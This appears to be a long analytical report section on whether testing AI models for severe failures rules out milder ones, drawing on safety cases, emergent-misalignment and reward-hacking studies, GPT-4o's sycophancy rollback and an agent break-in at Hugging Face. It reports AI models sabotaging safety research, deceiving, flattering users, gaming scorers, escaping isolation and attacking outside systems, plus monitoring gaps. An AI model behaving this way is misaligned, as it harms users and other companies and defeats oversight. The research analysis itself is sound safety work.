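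METR also checked some of the underlying facts. It asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model was doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not be negligible, and revised parts of its argument. METR's review listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft. METR's access was limited. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published and couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's figures.

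Anthropic reused most of the argument for a more capable model in 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 keeps eight of the nine pathways and drops leaks. That is consistent with the report's scope, because Anthropic thought leaks were far from catastrophic. But the report therefore omits the pathway that Anthropic had thought most likely to cause a significant incident.

Anthropic kept its ratings for the frequency and complexity of the remaining pathways, but some of its reassurances weakened. It downgraded monitoring from a strong to a moderate protection against the model copying itself to an outside server, and from moderate to weak against the model skewing government decisions. In the pilot, Anthropic thought deliberately poor work by the model was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given safety experiment or safeguard. For Opus 4.6, it raised that figure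 to quadruple. It also downgraded its limited dependence on AI for safety research from a moderate to a weak reassurance. Anthropic still concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and METR's 2026 review agreed.

Anthropic also widened its definition of the threat to include a model that contributes to a catastrophe by making "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", which is close to the category that DeepMind leaves out. Much of Anthropic's argument still concerns whether the model has dangerous goals and could hide them. But a model with excellent goals can still ruin an experiment by accident, so Anthropic has to rely more on people reviewing the work to address mistakes. The wider definition still covers only mistakes that could contribute to a catastrophe, so it excludes a false test report at an ordinary software company.

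The argument about safeguards has a similar gap. Anthropic argues that its security and monitoring would probably stop a small number of acute acts of sabotage, because these would require several difficult steps. It notes that this argument doesn't directly address simple misaligned actions spread over many tasks. For those, it relies mainly on evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals, along with considerations specific to each pathway. So even among routes to catastrophe, Anthropic doesn't assume that safeguards against acute sabotage also work against simple actions spread over many tasks.

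Anthropic also changed its claim about coverage. In the pilot, it declined to argue that its list of pathways was complete, and claimed only that its evidence could be used to argue that any severe sabotage pathway had been largely mitigated. In 2026, it claimed that the listed pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". To know that, Anthropic would need some idea of how much risk lies outside the list, yet it also says that nobody understands the range of such risks deeply. The claim may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement, and Anthropic gives no estimate to support it.

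### Assuming a higher risk level

When developers can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, they sometimes assume it has and apply the protections designed for that level. This is called precautionary classification, and it resembles the safeguard form of the bounding argument.

Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.6. Its safety policy requires a risk report of a particular standard for any model that crosses a certain threshold for AI research ability. Opus 4 hadn't crossed it, and Anthropic wrote the pilot report for practice. It was harder to tell whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it, because the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule this out. In one test of speeding up low-level code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new set-up. The test's threshold was 300-fold, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours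 of expert work.

Anthropic ultimately relied on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold but that a clear answer was difficult to reach. It had already committed to writing reports that meet the higher standard for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective assessment.

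The developer still published the results of the automated tests for completeness, but said it would probably stop running them because they no longer provided useful evidence. It didn't say that the stricter report made the tests unnecessary, or that the report covered milder failures.

Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar decisions about biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution. Both companies still published biology test results in their system cards, and Anthropic used some of them to argue that Opus 4 had not reached the next capability level.

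A precautionary classification can be a good reason not to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the developer will apply the stricter safeguards whatever the result, the test can't change that decision.

But other test results could still matter when a company assumes the worst about one capability. A company that requires approval for every deletion might find that the approval step doesn't work, or that its coding agent misreports one test in ten and needs someone to check its logs. An AI developer would likewise want to know whether its safeguards work and how close the model is to the next threshold.

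### Extending a result to a similar model

A developer can also test less by arguing that a new model is similar enough to an old one for the old results to still apply. The old model is then the bounding case for the new one.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for its pilot to cover, but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not. METR agreed about Opus 4.1, partly based on information that Anthropic had not made public.

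Training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so Anthropic expects nearly every newly trained model to need at least a partial repeat of the alignment tests. It exempts updates that use less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute and that it doesn't expect to change the model's alignment. The safety argument also doesn't cover a new model if its reasoning has improved by as much as AI in general did over three months in early 2025, or if it performs at least about as well as the earlier model but its written reasoning reveals much less of its thinking.

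For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its experience with Opus 4.5 as part of the evidence in its safety argument, but warned that such an argument could not show in advance that all future models are safe. The argument works only if the developer has already deployed a model with similar training, that model wasn't dramatically less capable than the new one, and close observation of it found no significant warning signs.

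Small differences can add up over several models. One 2026 condition requires a new model to have had less than five times as much of a certain kind of training as the previous model covered by the report. If two successive models each stayed just under that limit, the second would have had almost 25 times as much as the original. Anthropic reduces this problem by measuring improvements in reasoning against Opus 4.6 itself, so the comparison doesn't shift with each release.

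Google DeepMind similarly tests models at regular intervals. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will also be below the dangerous level. Its inability argument is meant to cover immediate successors for about four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They add that DeepMind will be working during those months to improve some of the abilities it argues its models lack, such as planning and awareness of context, because they make a model more useful.

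The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular large-scale risk by comparing it with a reference model that has already been fully assessed. The new model must perform at most negligibly better than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect it to cause that harm in new ways. The developer can then skip some of the usual work on that risk, including independent external evaluation.

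The rule applies to one risk at a time, so similarity on one risk doesn't count as similarity on another. That is sensible, since models that are much alike overall can still fail differently. Opus 4 seemed to Anthropic about as well aligned as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but perhaps slightly less prone to cheating on tasks and slightly more prone to drastic steps such as blackmail in simulated scenarios. Opus 4.6 generally cheated about as often as earlier models, but was moderately more likely to do more than the user had asked when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

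If a supplier replaces the company's coding agent with a newer version, an earlier finding about sabotage may still hold even though the rate of false test reports has changed. The company can check whether that rate has changed by comparing the new agent's reports with its command logs on a few hundred ordinary tasks.

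## Whether mild and severe failures occur together in AI models

The argument that a model without severe failures has no milder ones either often assumes that the same thing prevents both. For example, it assumes that whatever keeps a coding agent from deleting the database also keeps it from filing false test reports. Researchers have looked for common causes by training models to misbehave in one way and checking whether they start to misbehave in others, and by comparing many models' scores on different safety tests. They have found some strong connections. But a connection that lets evaluators rule out severe failures by testing for mild ones may be of little use for ruling out mild failures by testing for severe ones.

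### An association that helps in one direction

In a hypothetical example, evaluators test 100 models for database deletion and false reports, and the tests catch every model with either failure. Ten models delete the database, and 40 file false reports, including those ten.

| | Files false reports | Reports honestly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the database | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves the database alone | 30 | 60 | 90 |
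| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

None of the 60 honest models deletes the database, so a company could test only for false reports and safely pick any model that passed. A model that failed would have a 25% chance of being one that deletes the database, up from 10% before the test.

Testing only for deletion is much less useful. A model picked at random has a 40% chance of filing false reports. If it passes the deletion test, the chance is still 33%, because 30 of the 90 models that pass also file false reports.

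The association isn't weak. Every model with the severe failure also has the mild one, so the two failures could not be more closely linked, given how common each is. In general, if a share m of models has the mild failure and a smaller share s has the severe one, then

P(mild failure, given a pass on the severe test) ≥ (m − s) / (1 − s)

because excluding the models with the severe failure can remove at most s from the share with the mild one. With m at 40% and s at 10%, the minimum is one third. If only one model in 100 deleted databases, the minimum would be 39.4%, and passing the test would reveal almost nothing about false reports. The rarer the severe failure is, the less a company learns from not finding it.

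Passing a test for database deletion rules out false reports only if every model that files false reports also deletes databases. False reports could then be no more common than deletions, which is hard to reconcile with how often coding agents file false reports.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for a common cause comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they saw no such change in models trained on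 secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. So it seemed to matter that the model was giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated requests in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 questions. Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, and training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

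Training on subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. Still, training on subtle errors didn't lead to milder misbehaviour.

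These experiments start with a fairly mild fault and end with a more serious one. They give good reason to treat bad advice or insecure code as a warning that a model may have worse faults, but they don't show that a model with no serious faults gives good advice. The serious behaviour was also mostly in what the models said, and a model that recommends robbing a bank might not do anything comparable as an agent.

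The size of the effect varies widely. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after learning from wrong advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models separately on risky financial advice, encouragement of dangerous sports and bad medical advice. Only one of the six resulting models became noticeably misaligned on unrelated questions, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The researchers attribute the limited misalignment to the ordinary conversations they had mixed into the training. Developers' training also contains a lot of ordinary material, so the most dramatic experiments may overstate how far a mild fault would spread in practice.

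Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it improved the misaligned models. The bounding argument depends on a shared mechanism of this kind. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that no general direction of misalignment inside one model transfers to the others. They could largely predict where misbehaviour would appear from how similar the original model's representation of a question was to its representations of the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

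Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, adds that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that ask for the same kind of task than to prompts on the same topic. If that is also true of coding agents, misbehaviour learned while writing reports might spread to other reports more readily than to database administration, even though both are part of the same job.

### Which behaviours change together

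Most of these studies give each model a single score for misalignment, which can't show whether mild and severe failures rise together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on up to 3,202 items, excluding items from the same field as the training data.

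They express each change as a fraction of the room the model had to get worse. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5. The behaviours changed unevenly, as the table shows for four of the eight models. The last column covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hazards.

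| Model | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive while its CBRN results didn't change, so an evaluator who retested it only for CBRN risk would have missed the rise in deception. This is fairly direct evidence that protection against a severe failure can hold while protection against another failure weakens. Mild failures didn't all increase together either, since Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more sycophantic.

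The gap between deception and CBRN may be partly due to the scoring. A refusal counts as a safe answer to a CBRN request, so a model that keeps refusing keeps its good score, but the deception rates exclude refusals. Models also deceived 46% to 70% of the time before any fine-tuning, which makes the shifts look larger than the raw increases. For example, a model that started at 60% and shifted by 0.425 would end at 77%, an increase of 17 percentage points. The researchers trained each combination only once, and they don't rank the eight behaviours by severity. Deception can be very serious, but the kind that matters most to the company, a false test report, usually isn't.

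Domingues and colleagues also gave every model the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment. Scores on these questions correlated strongly (0.84) with the average shift across all eight behaviours, but poorly predicted which behaviours had changed. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the questions, they still typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, four times the difference expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on one set of wrong mathematics answers scored zero for misalignment on the questions, although their deception had shifted by 0.31 on average.

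### From cheating in training to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but models can learn to cheat during ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different approaches and gets a reward for results that score well. It may learn to reward hack, or earn the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by hard-coding answers to tests.

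In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can lead a model to worse behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers first trained a model on factual material about reward hacks, then gave it tasks where such hacks worked. The model learned to use them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways and even tried to sabotage safety research.

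The timing suggests that learning to cheat changed the model's behaviour more widely. Here, too, the mild failure is a warning of the severe one. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues weakened the link between them with a form of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so when nobody has asked. How far the effects of cheating spread therefore depends partly on how developers present cheating during training.

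Other models have cheated without becoming broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no general malice. Claude Opus 4 cheated narrowly, with no sign of wider deception. In the invented table, it would be among the 30 models with only the mild failure, and a company that tested only for the severe failure would pass all of them.

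OpenAI has tried to make good behaviour spread in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they saw no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked.

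In a stricter experiment, the special conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for deception and cheating. This is probably the best evidence that one cause can protect against several failures. However, some behaviours can improve and still be poor. For example, the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose only from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best.

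The training in these experiments also targeted good conduct in ordinary situations, such as admitting uncertainty about a medical claim, so the results don't show that training a model only to avoid catastrophes would make it honest about small things.

### Refusals of mild and severe requests

Training that concentrates on the worst requests could leave a model less guarded against milder ones. A developer with limited time may write most of its training examples about bombs and toxins. The model may then learn to recognise those subjects, which have a distinctive vocabulary, rather than harm in general. It may therefore miss a request for help reading a partner's private messages, which has no such vocabulary.

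Developers also don't want models to refuse harmless requests, and milder harmful requests are often hard to tell from harmless ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer could reduce complaints by relaxing refusals for all but the worst requests.

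The cleanest way to check for this pattern is to vary only the severity of a request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses a series of five increasingly severe requests about money. The first asks for help with a monthly budget, the second with moving money between accounts to avoid a fee. The third asks how to keep cash deposits below the reporting threshold, the fourth how to hide business income from the tax authority, and the fifth how to launder the proceeds of an illegal sale. Because the requests are worded alike, evaluators can be more confident that a jump in refusals reflects the intent behind the requests and not their phrasing.

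Researchers more often compare kinds of harm, which makes the results harder to interpret. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports how often a range of models declined requests in 14 categories. The models declined about 95% of requests about violent crime, 92% of those about sex crimes and 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. They complied with requests for specialised advice more than ten times as often as with requests about violent crime.

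One would expect this pattern if training focused on the worst requests, but it doesn't show that milder requests need more protection. A model may be right to answer many questions about medicine or law, so evaluators can't identify a gap in protection without knowing how many of the answers were unsafe.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) directly measures unsafe answers from assistants that process what a user sees and hears. Most models gave fewer unsafe answers than their own average when the risk was physical or financial, and more when it concerned privacy or psychological harm. MiniCPM-o 4.5's rate of unsafe answers was 9.2 percentage points below its average for physical harm and 8.4 points above it for psychological harm. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gave far fewer unsafe answers overall but was still disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

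*Pressure Reveals Character*, which tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, has a similar result. The models averaged 4.65 out of 5 for handling requests for harmful content but only 2.56 for protecting privacy, the lowest average of all. Almost every model did well on harmful content, while privacy scores ranged from 1.22 to 5.00, so a company would learn very little about how a model handles private data by testing it on harmful content.

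These results fit the theory that developers have concentrated on the most obvious dangers. But physical danger may also be easier for models to recognise, or the researchers may have written harder scenarios about privacy. Privacy violations and psychological harm also aren't always mild. These studies compared finished models, so they can't separate the effects of training from the other explanations. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on equal numbers of examples, one only on the worst requests and the other on requests of every severity, and compare their refusals at each level.

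*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two training methods, though not to find out whether mild and severe failures occur together. The older method trained models to refuse harmful requests, while the newer one trained them to give whatever help they safely could. A separate model graded the harm of unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on both severity and likelihood. Models trained with the newer method gave fewer unsafe answers, and those answers were less harmful.

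Severe and mild failures don't always fall together like this. Suppose a model gives 10 highly harmful answers and 20 mildly harmful ones in 1,000 requests, and new training makes eight of the highly harmful answers mildly harmful but changes nothing else. The training would be worth doing, and a test for severe failures would show an 80% improvement, but mildly harmful answers would rise from 20 to 28.

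### Correlations across safety tests

If the same thing prevented many kinds of failure, models that did well on one safety test should also do well on others. *Pressure Reveals Character* offers the best support for this. Across the 24 models it tested, scores on its 37 behaviours had an average correlation of 0.54 with one another, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A single statistical factor could account for 60% of the variation between models. Petrova and Burden, who ran the study, suggest that evaluators might eventually test a few well-chosen behaviours as a proxy for the rest.

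Self-preservation was an exception, with a slightly negative relationship to the common factor. The factor also partly reflects general ability, since its correlation with an index of model capabilities was 0.72. Developers who train their models against one kind of failure often train them against others too, so the failures would decline together even if preventing one did not help prevent the others. They could then stop declining together as soon as a developer neglected one of them.

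Other studies find that different failures are much less closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to describe them: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a model that reliably refuses to help criminals may be no more truthful than one that doesn't. However, the main truthfulness test consists of general questions, so it may not predict whether an agent reports its own work honestly.

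Agent tests can disagree just as sharply. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not completing harmful tasks, but when it had to judge records of other agents' work, it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless ones. The correlation between these two measures had been −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but it was 0.02 with 18. The researchers point out that strong correlations easily arise by chance in such small groups.

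Studies disagree partly because they test differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlated weakly even when they were meant to measure the same thing. In one analysis, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI model, predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models similarly about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. *Pressure Reveals Character* used one style of scenario and one AI judge, which may have made the behaviours it tested look more closely related than they are.

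Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but they compared only OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. Models from one company probably differ less than models from nine, which tends to lower correlations. So the correlation for models in general may be between 0.107 and 0.54.

Even if the correlation were very high, the company could not use it to work out how often its agent fails, because a correlation only reflects how models compare with one another. If every model began filing false reports in an extra 10% of its tasks, the correlation between false reports and database deletions would not change, and neither would any result on the deletion test.

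## Mild failures that add up or lead to severe harm

Whether or not mild and severe failures share a cause, a bounding argument must assume that no failure in the class does more harm than the severe case. This assumption can be false even though evaluators choose the severe case for being the worst. A milder failure can do more harm if it affects enough people, spreads through connected systems, or leads an AI system to do something much worse.

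### Small harms to many users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

One flattering answer is a mild failure by almost any standard. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the sycophantic update did an average of $2 of harm to each of them (the $2 is invented), the total would be $1 billion, which is the financial threshold for severe harm in the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

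OpenAI had tested the update with standard sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It had also asked experts to try the model by hand and given it to a small group of users. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned malicious users but also covered the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

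None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. It did test for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the other results were good and the trial users liked the model, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

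The user trial may have made the problem worse, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It suspects that several changes, each beneficial on its face, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

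The update passed OpenAI's safety tests but had a fault, sycophancy, that OpenAI considered serious enough to withdraw it within days. OpenAI says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice wasn't a primary focus at the time. That was a decision about priority, and OpenAI didn't claim that good results on severe risks covered sycophancy.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of mental distress in a typical week. About 0.07% of active users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Out of 500 million users, that would be 350,000, 750,000 and 750,000 people. A failure that harms only vulnerable people could therefore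 reach many of them.

Some people in any large population are in distress, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, or how many people it harmed. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly and that it has to accept some false positives to detect such rare conversations. If it flags 70 out of 100,000 users (0.07%) and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000, about 50 of the 70 are mistakes. It may also miss people who are in danger.

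OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An updated version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers, so 27% isn't the previous version's success rate in ordinary use. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

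Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to much worse harm. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm to his misuse of the product. A mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In another suit, parents allege that GPT-4o advised their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medication (Black Enterprise, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026). OpenAI called that case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

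These are allegations, and none of the three outlets reports a court finding that ChatGPT caused a death. The suits also don't establish what the April 2025 update did. If a court accepted such a claim, even one sycophantic conversation could count as a severe failure. Without such a finding, the argument that sycophancy can outweigh a more severe failure depends mostly on how many people sycophancy affects.

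### One error in a connected system

The two counterexamples that external reviewers raised against DeepMind's inability argument were failures of ordinary software, not of AI.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

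One crashed computer is usually a nuisance, and a firm can absorb the cost of one mistaken order. These errors became expensive because each company's faulty change got past its ordinary checks and directly affected a very large number of computers or trades.

The company with the coding agent could make the same kind of mistake about wrong edits. Suppose all but one in 10,000 wrong edits cost $50 each, as in an earlier example, and the exception changes a settings file that every customer's software reads. That edit costs the company $1 million, as much as losing the database did in that example. The average cost of a wrong edit rises to about $150, but evaluators who examined 100 of them would have a 99% chance of seeing only the $50 kind.

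A larger sample would help, but finding out where the agent's edits go would be quicker. That depends on the company's systems, so evaluators can't learn it by testing the agent in isolation. DeepMind's reviewers similarly couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" of Gemini 2.5 Pro meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A coding error that might waste a research team's afternoon could disrupt services worldwide if it got into one of those products. The reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

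The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents show how much one error can cost, but not how often an AI agent would make one.

### From cheating on a test to breaking into a company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to the public.

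The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it.

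Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions, but it also describes agents that kept going for days because of what they believed about the scorer. That belief was wrong, because the scorer didn't check how they had obtained an answer. The attack did not improve their scores.

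OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

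Breaking into another company is a severe act, but the known damage is far below the thresholds for severe harm that OpenAI and DeepMind's reviewers use. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

Cheating on a test is usually much milder. OpenAI says most of it consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. But in the training experiments described earlier, models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In the Hugging Face case, the agents severely harmed another company's security while still trying to cheat on the original test.

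OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. During training, it had unintentionally rewarded some agents for cheating by probing the systems around them, and this probing became more common in one of the runs that contributed to the research model. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to a run of the same cybersecurity test and advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable. OpenAI repaired the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several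 warnings and failed to act on others.

On June 26, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was partly reassured because the model cheated openly and OpenAI had detected and reported its misbehaviour. It thought OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. But two weeks later, OpenAI failed to catch a severe act in time.

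The incident doesn't refute METR's reasoning outright. METR hadn't evaluated the research model responsible for most of the attack, and the agents were open about their intentions in their written reasoning. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running a monitor on that test. So the misbehaviour was probably easy to detect, as METR had suggested, but METR's evidence couldn't guarantee that anyone would be monitoring for it.

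The rate of a mild failure can be a useful measure of severe risk if that failure sometimes escalates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats on one task in 20 and that one cheat in 100,000 leads to an intrusion. In 3,000 test tasks, evaluators should expect about 150 cheats and will almost certainly see no intrusion. Over a million tasks, though, the agent would cheat about 50,000 times, and the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 39%. If the share of cheats that escalate stays the same, halving the cheating rate halves the expected number of intrusions.

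That calculation assumes agents act independently, which they didn't at Hugging Face. During the main part of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in. Once one agent had found a way in, the others needed much less skill and luck to follow.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In later tests, it found that its production set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A company using the released product therefore can't estimate its own risk from this incident. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out errors or deception in its analysis.

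### Whether evaluators just chose the wrong severe case

A defender of bounding arguments could reply that these examples only show that evaluators chose the wrong severe case. If a sycophantic update can harm millions of people, that should have been the severe case. If one wrong edit can disable every customer's software, evaluators should have tested for that instead of a lost database. With the right severe case, no milder failure would do more harm.

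This is logically correct. A counterexample to the premise shows only that evaluators chose the wrong bounding case, and they can always choose a worse one. But to know that it is worse, they have to find out how often milder failures happen, how far they spread and what they lead to, and the bounding argument was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Evaluators who choose a worse case may also end up having to run the test they wanted to skip. For example, OpenAI has to measure how sycophantic an update is to find out whether it will flatter millions of people, so testing for the worse case would be almost the same as testing for the mild one.

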